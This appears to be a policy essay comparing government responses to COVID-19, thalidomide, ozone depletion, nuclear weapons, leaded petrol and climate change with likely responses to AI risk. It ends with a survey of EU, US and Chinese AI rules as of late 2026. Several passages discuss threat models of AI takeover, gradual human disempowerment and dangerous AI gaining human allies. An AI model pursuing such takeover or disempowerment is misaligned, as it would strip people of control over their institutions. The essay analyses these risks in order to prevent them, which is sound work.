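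British ministers relied without good reason on assurances that the country was prepared for a pandemic. A high score on the Global Health Security Index was similarly weak evidence of preparedness, because nobody had tested whether a government with good plans would carry them out in time.

On this evidence, tested guarantees worked best, though a new vaccine could not help during the first wave. Feedback loops worked second best where governments had built them beforehand. Governments used rules as a fallback, and the rules caused the most damage when governments had neglected everything else.

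### A treaty that nobody can sign yet

The Independent Panel wanted COVID-19 to be the last pandemic to cause such devastation. *No time to gamble* (2024), by the Panel's chairs, says that at the current rate of change, it will not be.

Governments have since strengthened some of the international rules on pandemics. In 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, which cover how countries report outbreaks, to add a higher level of alert for pandemic emergencies. They had also agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO adopted on 20 May 2025. The treaty is legally binding in principle, but it will open for signature only after countries adopt an annex on sharing pathogens, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas.

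The annex is meant to set the terms on which countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines and drugs. Poorer countries have good reason to want this in writing after what happened in 2021. Buder (2026) reports in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that on 22 May 2026 the WHO's members extended the talks by a year because they still disagreed on basic matters. African countries and the European Union have proposed rival systems. Both would have binding contracts, but they differ over who holds the data and when a company that uses it would start to owe something in return.

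In September 2026, negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). That month, one of the agreement's original architects warned that delay could put it at risk (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In November, the members repeated their commitment to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Sixty countries would then have to ratify the agreement before it took effect. The United States had left the negotiations in January 2025.

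Even if everything goes to plan, the treaty will take more than seven years from the declaration of January 2020. Britain's first lockdown began 53 days after that declaration. The treaty is taking longer mostly because few people felt they were in an emergency by the time countries were negotiating it. The Independent Panel describes a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments lose interest in prevention as soon as an outbreak fades from memory.

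### Three chances to respond

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna argued that with COVID-19 the world mostly wasted its chances to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. A slow AI takeoff should give society the same chances, because people would live through enormous changes before the most extreme ones. Krakovna used Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Growth would therefore reach about 19 percent a year before it reached 100 percent.

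Governments had learned something from SARS, but the lessons did not carry over to a virus that spreads without symptoms. Similarly, methods that work on weaker AI may fail on stronger AI with different properties. Western governments had at least a month's warning and could have bought protective equipment cheaply in that time, but most didn't. If they failed to prepare for a danger as familiar as an epidemic, they might do worse with AI, whose dangers are harder to picture. There was still no consensus about the virus in March 2020, when people were dismissing it as "just like the flu." That sounded prudent, while anyone who wanted to act early risked looking panicky.

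Krakovna concluded that without better institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. In a later review she still thought the comparison held, and added that several countries had banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading there. But she thought governments had generally responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that they could improve with practice, at least on warnings that resemble earlier ones.

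She pointed to one warning that governments had ignored. The virus might have escaped from a laboratory, yet there had been no significant new effort to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous work of this kind. The order applies only to research that the US government pays for.

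### Why AI might be easier

Rohin Shah, whose newsletter summarised Krakovna's essay, accepted that the response had been poor but thought AI would differ in ways that make failure less likely. One difference was how new the problems would be. The pandemic brought problems that recent epidemics had not, such as a worldwide shortage of masks and the first long stay-at-home orders in the United States. Shah expected the effects of misalignment to become more serious as AI got stronger, but the underlying causes to change much less, so researchers could work on those causes early.

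Krakovna replied that the shortage of protective equipment was easy to predict. Another reader argued that governments had failed at problems they already understood. Shah conceded that this weakened the point about novelty, but he kept the other two points.

The more important one was time, because most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for COVID-19 but would be fast enough if people had years to make decisions about AI. This is a good reply if AI sets off the same kind of emergency response. But Shah himself said that AI might never produce a specific crisis that speeds up decisions. If it doesn't, the pandemic treaty is a better guide than the lockdowns, and its seven-year timeline would be long even in a slow takeoff.

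Krakovna made a related distinction between the response in 2020, which resembles what might happen in a takeoff lasting months, and the world's readiness before 2020, which resembles what might happen in a slow takeoff. The world did worst on readiness. Governments had 17 years between SARS and COVID-19 to prepare, and few outside East Asia used them well.

Shah also argued that people can prevent dangerous AI from being built, but can't stop new diseases from appearing. Krakovna answered that safer laboratories and less contact with wild animals would prevent some pandemics. Shah agreed, but thought it unclear whether society had neglected such measures, given what it knew at the time. He said he would be pretty pessimistic if safety depended on noticing failures in powerful AI and then mobilising quickly. His optimism therefore depends on people acting early on the faults of weaker systems,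 which is much closer to what South Korea did after MERS than to what most countries did after SARS.

Barnett objected to the comparison because he thought COVID-19 was more like a fast takeoff. The virus appeared suddenly, whereas AI would do a lot of visible work long before it transformed the world. Krakovna replied that people might still not see the danger. If every home had a capable robot, some owners would take the risks of AI more seriously, while others would point out that their robot wasn't trying to take over the world. This is a serious problem for gradual disempowerment, because each robot could be harmless on its own.

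### When the response becomes political

Wei Dai, responding to Krakovna, predicted that AI risk would become politicised and that dangerous AI would easily find human allies who would obstruct a response. Improving institutions would then have to include large reforms to democratic politics, which people have long wanted but found no easy way to achieve. He was already pessimistic before COVID-19, and the pandemic mainly gave him a clearer picture of how coordination might fail.

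The American experience fits the prediction about politics, because even a vaccine that protected the people who took it could become a matter of party loyalty. Wallace and colleagues (2023) compared deaths among registered voters in Ohio and Florida. Once every adult could get a vaccine, the excess death rate was 43 percent higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The study covered only two states and had no data on which individuals were vaccinated, but the gap opened mostly after vaccines became available.

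Politicisation may be partly avoidable. Paxton, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, agrees with a group of American experts that partisan divisions over COVID-19 resulted from failed policies more than they caused them. If so, an early and competent response to AI might keep disagreement from becoming entrenched. Polls already show liberals becoming more afraid of AI while conservatives are not, but both parties still largely agree that AI should stay under human control.

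Public suspicion of technology could also help bring about a response. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that COVID-19 showed that people are very wary of new technology, which might turn into serious opposition to AI. A critic asked why such a wary society still allowed gain-of-function research. Ngo admitted that opponents weren't very rational about their targets, and noted that an earlier American ban on the research had not lasted. AI would probably attract more opposition than an obscure kind of virology, but a society that resists technology in general can still fail to oppose the most dangerous examples.

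### What a mediocre response would cost

By 2022 there was a longer record of the pandemic to learn from, and *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* argued that people should expect the median outcome, neither an excellent response nor a total failure. It predicted that partial solutions and improvised alignment would probably have to be enough, and that governments would be unlikely to ban advanced AI. Once advanced AI existed, the essay argued, people would have to live with it even if it killed millions, as they have had to live with the virus. It also predicted plenty of misinformation.

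A reader asked what would follow if humanity died in the median outcome too, and imagined two worlds. The first has a 48 percent chance of a good future from partly aligned AI and only a 1 percent chance of extinction, while the second has a 97 percent chance of extinction or worse. A mediocre response is good news in the first world but useless in the second. Which world we are in depends on how hard the problem is, so nobody can infer it from how governments usually perform. COVID-19 killed well under 1 percent of humanity, and the death toll would have stayed more or less within that limit even if the response had been considerably worse.

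In a 2023 debate over an essay by the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, one reader was reassured by how quickly attitudes to COVID-19 had changed between February and March 2020, and thought humanity tended to find solutions just in time. Another replied that COVID-19 and climate change were easy problems, yet humanity had suffered 10 to 100 times more damage from them than necessary. By the same ratio, this reader argued, if an ideal response to AI still lost 1 percent of the future's value, the actual response might lose 10 to 100 percent. The first reader objected that nobody can measure what a perfect response would have achieved.

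The objection is fair, because the multiplier depends heavily on the comparison. Britain's reported death rate in 2020 was about 60 times South Korea's, which is within the range. But the inquiry estimated that England's first-wave deaths were only about twice what they would have been if lockdown had started a week earlier.

A deeper problem with applying a multiplier to AI is that the harm from delay may not grow gradually. A late lockdown still saved lives, because every infection it prevented was worth preventing. If disempowerment has a point of no return, a response that could prevent nearly all the harm just before that point might achieve almost nothing shortly after it. Apart from individual deaths, the pandemic gives no example of such an irreversible loss.

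### AI pays its users

Incentives may matter more than the relative difficulty of the problems, which was the main focus of both sides in these debates. The 2022 essay noted in passing that COVID was "essentially pure threat". Hardly anyone wanted to catch it, and companies could earn billions by helping to stop it. Many businesses opposed lockdowns, but they were trying to avoid the cost of the response and had no interest in the virus spreading.

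AI benefits the people who adopt it, whereas no comparable group had a reason to help COVID-19 spread. A firm that automates its accounts saves money immediately, and a government that wants to slow adoption has to take something valuable from the firm. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, Critch describes gradual loss of control as "effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans". He expects 1 to 10 percent of people to tolerate an economy with less and less place for humans, and to gain power from it until AI replaces them too.

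*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found that respondents gave AI developers and governments most of the responsibility for preventing harm but considered other groups more vulnerable. Aviation and medicine have a similar division, and strict regulation makes manufacturers in those fields take responsibility. According to the study, comparable mechanisms for AI are new or missing, and without outside constraints, those most responsible have structural reasons not to act.

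A commenter on Critch's essay countered that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. They may need only to agree that the danger is real and on what to do about it, and AI could help them with both. This argument is more persuasive about extinction than about disempowerment, because disempowerment might leave those same people rich and, for a while, in charge.

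The other difference is that automation could make governments need people less, which the pandemic did not do. They still needed nurses and taxpayers, and their leaders could fall ill too, as the British prime minister did when he was taken into intensive care. Governments therefore still had reasons to respond, even though some became less able to as people grew tired of restrictions and lost trust in ministers who broke their own rules.

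Competition among countries sharpens the contrast. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished between problems that one good effort can solve for everyone and problems in which the weakest effort determines the result. A vaccine is close to the first kind, because a company in one country can invent it for the whole world. New Zealand could also protect its people by closing its border, even while other countries failed to contain the virus. A country that kept humans in charge of its economy and army would have no comparable protection from rivals that did not. A cheap and reliable alignment method might work more like a vaccine, if developers everywhere wanted to use it.

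### How far to change one's mind

Krakovna called COVID-19 a minor update to her views on AI risk, since governments had done only a little worse than she expected. A minor update seems about right for most people. Suppose somebody in 2019 gave even odds that society would respond to advanced AI in time. If the record of the pandemic is one and a half times as likely in a world that will fail as in one that will succeed, their estimate should fall from 50 to 40 percent. The ratio is a judgement, but anyone who chose a much larger one would have to ignore the vaccines and the countries that did well, and would be treating about 200 governments as independent tests when many of them were copying one another.

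The incentives described above were equally good reasons to worry about AI before the pandemic, so they don't justify a larger update. They do make the successes of the pandemic response less reassuring, because those came when people could see the harm and almost nobody profited from it.

COVID-19 should reduce confidence in a timely response to AI more for anyone who was relying on governments to prepare before the harm arrived, because most governments had ample warning of a pandemic, failed to prepare, and are still negotiating. Someone who thought governments would never put safety ahead of the economy could reasonably become more confident, because by early April 2020 governments had asked or ordered about half of humanity to stay at home.

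## What other crises show

COVID-19 was a single, fast-moving crisis. Five older dangers give a better idea of how much the response lag can vary: thalidomide, ozone depletion, nuclear weapons, climate change and leaded petrol. They are not a random sample, so their average lag means little, but comparing them helps to explain why governments acted on one danger within a year and took half a century to act on another.

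A measure counts as effective below only if it was binding and its benefits lasted.

| Danger | First good evidence | First effective measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | November 1961: a doctor links the drug to birth defects | October 1962: US drug law | 11 months |
| Ozone depletion | June 1974: two chemists publish their theory | January 1989: Montreal Protocol takes effect | 14½ years |
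| Nuclear weapons | August 1945: Hiroshima | March 1970: Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | 24½ years |
| Climate change | 1979: US National Academy of Sciences report | 2005: binding limits in Europe | about 26 years |
| Leaded petrol | October 1924: refinery workers die in New Jersey | July 1974: US petrol stations must offer unleaded | almost 50 years |

Some of these dates are debatable. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet, and counting from then makes the lag 109 years. Treating the European limits of 2005 as the response is also generous, because global emissions kept rising.

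### A bill that was already written

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and women in dozens of countries took it for morning sickness. It harmed more than 10,000 babies, many of whom were born with shortened or missing limbs. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, told Grünenthal that the drug was the likely cause, and the company stopped German sales within two weeks.

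Most American families escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused since 1960 to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. Congress had given the FDA this power in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people. A newspaper told Kelsey's story in July 1962, and by October the United States had a much stronger law, which required companies to prove that a drug worked before they could sell it.

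That requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. It came from Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mostly over prices. His bill was in trouble until the scandal. So the lag was short partly because Kefauver had already designed the reform. Enforcement took much longer. The FDA also had to review more than 3,000 drugs already on sale, and was still finishing in 1984.

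### Why DuPont changed sides

The ozone layer filters out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying this layer. Several countries banned CFCs in nonessential sprays in the late 1970s, when the danger was still a theory, according to *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2012), a history by the UN's environment agency, UNEP.

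If those bans counted as the first effective measure, the lag would be about four years. But by the mid-1980s, growth in other uses of CFCs had more than cancelled out the reduction, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Official estimates of future ozone loss had fallen from more than 10 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, stopped funding research into substitutes because customers would not buy a more expensive gas while the cheap one was legal.

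In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning much faster than anyone had predicted. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs were responsible, but the image of a "hole" frightened people in a way that a declining trend had not. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

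DuPont had endorsed international limits a year before the Montreal Protocol was signed. The company's own scientists had concluded that growing production would damage the ozone layer, and its managers expected strict American rules anyway. It also stood to make money, because CFCs had become a poor business and substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much. Only a few companies had the skill to make the substitutes, and they needed governments to create the market by restricting CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe call this kind of alliance between environmentalists and industry "the green and the greedy".

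The original treaty was weak. It covered eight chemicals and required only a 50 percent cut in CFCs. But its members could tighten the limits on those chemicals without waiting for every country to ratify the change, and expert panels reported regularly on whether they should. By 2011 members had cut their use of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 percent, and the list had grown to nearly 100 chemicals.

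Membership of the Montreal Protocol grew because the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A former negotiator recalls in an oral history from ADST, an American diplomatic association, that industrialised countries made almost all CFCs in 1987, so losing trade with them was a serious threat. Every country eventually joined, and UNEP reports that members never had to enforce the trade sanctions.

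Scientists can also catch cheats by sampling the air, even if a country misreports its production. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of CFC-11, a gas that countries had agreed to stop making. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* traces much of the problem to eastern China, where emissions had returned to their earlier level by 2019. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* describes how two independent monitoring networks detected the turnaround.

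The treaty still exempts CFCs and similar substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that these uses are slowing the recovery. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* puts expected recovery over Antarctica at about 2066, 92 years after the first warning. Unusual weather made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years, but NOAA (2026) says it would have been larger still without the cuts. Ozone can recover on its own once the chemicals are gone, but there is no reason to expect lost political influence to do the same.

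### Rivals who could not check on each other

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. It would inspect every country, and no great power could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give them up first, and disliked both the inspections and the loss of its veto. So the plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

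Nuclear weapons had visible victims and few producers, but that was not enough to stop an arms race. The bombs had killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and in 1946 only the United States could make them. However, a country had no substitute for the bomb if a rival might have one, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could verify that the other had stopped. The treaty of 1963 banned all nuclear tests except those underground, which were left out largely because they were the hardest to detect from abroad and the two sides could not agree on inspections.

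The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 sent inspectors into the civilian nuclear plants of countries that had promised not to build weapons. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it today. The treaty did much less about the countries that already had the bomb. Their stockpiles peaked at around 70,000 warheads in 1986, and Washington and Moscow didn't agree to let inspectors into each other's missile bases until the next year.

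Although these inspections inspired several proposals for an AI treaty, their record is mixed. Iraq ran a secret weapons program while subject to inspection, and the program's discovery in 1991 led to wider powers for inspectors. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

### Two slow cases

Lead in petrol stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924, five workers making the additive in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, some of them after violent hallucinations. The US Surgeon General called a conference, sales stopped for a while, and a committee decided in 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. It asked for more research, but for the next 40 years scientists paid by the industry did most of it.

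Manufacturers of leaded gasoline made their factories safer. That protected the workers but also removed the most visible victims, while far more people breathed in small amounts of lead from traffic. Companies could similarly fix the AI accidents that make the news while people continue to lose influence gradually.

The lead industry finally faced an opponent of its own size when carmakers came to need unleaded fuel. A 1970 US law required cleaner exhaust, and carmakers planned to meet it with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

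Climate change has no equivalent of DuPont or the catalytic converter. The 1979 report estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius, and later research has mostly narrowed that range. But thousands of companies produce fossil fuels, nearly everyone uses them, and for decades the alternatives cost much more. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 percent higher than in 1990. The most encouraging change is that the price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 percent during the 2010s, helped by subsidies in Germany and China.

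### Short periods in which law can change

Political scientists call a sudden disaster that draws attention to a neglected problem a focusing event. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out when such events change policy. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil along the coast of Alaska, and the outrage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less effect on legislation. Birkland attributes the difference partly to the damage, which was plainly visible in Alaska but intangible at Three Mile Island.

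*Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* also warns that not every disaster works as a focusing event. It draws on the political scientist John Kingdon's idea that law changes when attention to a problem, a ready proposal and political will come together. Having a proposal ready matters because officials have little time to invent a policy during an emergency. Kefauver's bill fits this idea well, as does New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, where Surminski and co-authors found that whether a disaster leads to action may depend heavily on earlier planning and organisations' existing capabilities.

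Governments may also lack the money to respond to a crisis. Galanis et al. (2026) model how a flood or wildfire makes voters more worried about climate change while rebuilding uses up the budget, so greater concern may not lead to a climate law. A large AI accident could have the same effect if governments had to spend months restoring a power grid or a payments system.

Crises can also push policy in the wrong direction. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Americans saw that they might be losing a technological race, and Congress funded faster technological development. An alarming AI system from a Chinese company could easily lead the US government to speed up AI development in the same way.

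### Voters and the price of prevention

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward politicians for preventing harm. They combined data from the country's 3,141 counties on federal spending, votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and damage from storms, floods and other causes. They compared each county with itself over time to remove the effect of permanent differences between counties, and adjusted for national swings in each election.

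Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the vote for the president's party. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes. Yet by one estimate, each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, almost 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

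By their estimate, an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief, so a president who spent $10 million on relief could expect about 370 votes. The same money spent on preparedness would save the country perhaps $150 million but win no votes. That saving is an average over past projects, so the next project might save less, but it would have to save far less for neglecting preparedness to make sense.

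There is only weak evidence that voters ignored preparedness projects because they are short-sighted, since they also ignored projects that began and ended within one presidential term. They rewarded money paid directly to individuals, but relief that went to whole communities, for example to clear debris, won no detectable votes.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do want prevention. In large national surveys, most people favoured more spending on it, even at the cost of higher taxes or less relief, and said they would reward candidates who provided it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures. The paper suggests that voters seldom hear about prevention, whereas relief makes the news. It also cites research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about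 relief.

The two studies are compatible, because people can want something and still not vote for the politician who delivers it. Similarly, most Americans in 2026 wanted independent AI safety standards, but hardly any chose a candidate because of AI.

For gradual disempowerment, the equivalent of disaster relief would be a monthly payment to people who had lost their jobs. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest this would be popular. Keeping trained staff in a welfare office so that the city could still overrule its software is more like building a flood defence, and a mayor who paid for it might get no credit. Politicians could therefore respond to AI generously and in time to prevent poverty, while doing little to stop people from losing influence.

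### Which case AI resembles

The comparison below gives AI two rows because building stronger AI and handing decisions to it are different activities. "Yes" means a feature tends to shorten the lag. "Weak opposition" means the people who profit from the danger are poorly organised or have changed sides.

| | Visible victims | Few producers | Ready substitutes | Weak opposition | Easy checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
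| Thalidomide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Ozone depletion | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Leaded petrol | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Climate change | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Building stronger AI | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Handing decisions to AI | No | No | Partly | No | No |

These are rough judgements, and five cases are too few to test five features. Leaded petrol scores better than climate change but took almost twice as long, probably because the industry controlled the research and the United States had no environmental regulator until 1970.

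Building stronger AI most resembles building nuclear weapons, because a few companies in a few countries do it, each fears what the others will do, and outsiders can see a data centre without knowing what it is computing. Handing decisions to AI most resembles climate change, because millions of firms and offices each gain a little from doing it, while the total effect may be harmful. Gradual disempowerment happens through these handovers, so climate change is its closest match today.

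That is discouraging, but the phase-out of leaded gasoline suggests a way to improve the odds. Governments could regulate the refineries instead of policing every motorist. They could similarly regulate the few companies that supply the strongest AI, though this would work less well as more capable models became free to download.

Some AI companies might also follow DuPont and support rules that suited them better than their rivals. But DuPont was giving up a stagnant product and had a better one to sell, while rules on AI would restrict the leading AI companies' main business. A closer parallel to the carmakers would be a powerful industry that loses money when AI goes wrong, possibly insurers.

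DuPont could pause its research on replacements for CFCs for several years and then resume it. The replacement for an automated decision, however, is usually a decision by a person, and delay makes that replacement worse because caseworkers who stop assessing claims gradually forget how.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives further reasons to expect trouble. Inspectors and health officials can usually agree on what counts as a nuclear accident or an outbreak, but AI causes many kinds of harm with unclear boundaries. Older safety systems also developed through decades of practice, and AI may not allow that much time. In laboratory games about climate change, players who don't know how much damage will trigger a catastrophe contribute too little to prevent it, even if they all want to avoid it. Disempowerment may pose the same problem, since nobody knows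 where its point of no return is.

Mengesha proposes that AI companies, cloud providers and governments file plans for what they would do in specified emergencies. Officials would then have plans ready to use when a disaster made new measures possible.

Leading AI scientists signed a warning about extinction in May 2023. If the lag after that warning were as long as the one for ozone, it would end around the end of 2037, or in 2049 if it were as long as the one for climate change. These dates are not forecasts, but either lag could be too long even in a slow takeoff.

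### Crises that left nobody to study them

Humanity survived all of these dangers, and it could not have studied one that it didn't survive. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) called this blind spot an "anthropic shadow". If many worlds each faced five dangers, and each danger had a 20 percent chance of ending civilisation, about a third of the worlds would survive all five. Historians in those worlds would see a perfect record and might conclude that people always cope, even though civilisation had ended in the other two thirds.

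Survivorship bias is a serious problem when drawing lessons from nuclear weapons, but not from thalidomide or leaded petrol. Those two could never have killed everyone, so the delays in responding to them are fair evidence of how governments behave. For nuclear weapons, near misses are more informative than the fact that we survived. In September 1983, after 20 years of arms control, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and a good deal depended on the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, who guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

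A different bias makes the record look worse than it is, because people tend to forget disasters that were prevented. Programmers spent years fixing the year-2000 bug, little went wrong on the day, and people still argue about whether the work was necessary. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide would also be obscure if the drug hadn't caused birth defects in Europe, which showed what she had prevented.

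None of the five technologies could do the work of the people responding to it. Lead came closest to weakening them, since it harms children's brains. McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimated that it had lowered Americans' IQs by an average of 2.6 points. But the country still had chemists to measure the lead, officials to write the rules and members of Congress who needed votes. Americans wasted their first chance to deal with leaded petrol in 1926, but they got another almost 50 years later because those people were still in charge.

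## Regulations and whether they can keep pace

When Congress took on leaded petrol in 1970, it had the advantage that the additive was the same one that had killed refinery workers in 1924. AI changes much faster. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 without rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots and agents. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, while governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating the Act, and they had to add a chapter on these models.

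### What binds developers in December 2026

The finished Act became law in August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. It bans nine practices, including harmful manipulation and social scoring, according to the European Commission's guide, *AI Act*. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading developers have signed, lists four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and manipulation of large numbers of people. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the developers' legal duties on 2 August 2026. The office can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue.

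The Act comes closest to gradual disempowerment in its rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets welfare benefits. An office that uses AI for these purposes must have someone oversee it who has the competence, training and authority to overrule it. This could stop a council from keeping the legal right to reverse a decision while losing the staff who could do so. (Trelleborg's Ernst would probably escape, because the Act leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people.)

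But the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for the rest (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but he calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only given itself more time.

Even then, regulators will look at systems one at a time. A city could assign a trained overseer to each of a hundred programs and still leave residents with hardly anyone to argue with. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, where competitive pressure is often greatest.

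California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. The large ones must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly tell the state about the risks of models they use internally. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For comparison, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

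New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers similar catastrophes and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both states define the harm by the number of deaths or the dollar value of the damage, and gradual disempowerment may never produce an incident that reaches either threshold.

No federal statute deals specifically with the safety of advanced AI, and several proposals in Congress would have overridden the states' laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes a renewed Republican attempt by that November. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though a president can't repeal a state law by order.

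Newer proposals offer federal rules in return. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, both representatives backed the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports under uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

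*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a stronger draft that senators were considering. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. A company could appeal to a federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December.

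A single national standard makes sense for models that companies sell everywhere, and a power to block releases would be stronger than anything in SB 53. The risk is that Congress overrides the states and then fails to agree on adequate rules of its own. Three years would be a very long wait at the current pace of AI.

China regulates public AI services more closely. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces these rules, which forbid content that threatens state power. They don't apply to models that a company has developed but not offered to the public. Some Chinese rules protect individuals from AI's influence. Since 2022, users have had the right to switch off personalised recommendations, and draft rules from December 2025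 would make providers of AI companions watch for emotional dependence. But the system as a whole does much more to protect the state's influence over the public than to protect people's say in government.

| Rules | Status | Harm covered | Who enforces | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, powerful models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Catastrophic misuse, loss of control, mass manipulation | EU AI Office | Slightly, through manipulation |
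| EU, high-risk uses | Mostly from December 2027 | Unsafe or unfair decisions about people | Mainly national authorities | Partly, through human oversight |
| California SB 53 | In force | Catastrophic incidents | Attorney general | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Catastrophic incidents | Attorney general and a new state office | No |
| US federal law | No AI safety statute | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Federal Trade Commission | No |
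| China | In force | Mainly threats to security and public order | Cyberspace Administration | Slightly, through users' rights |

The contract that American screenwriters won in 2023 restricts the handover of work to AI more directly than most of these laws do.

### Eleven doublings

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

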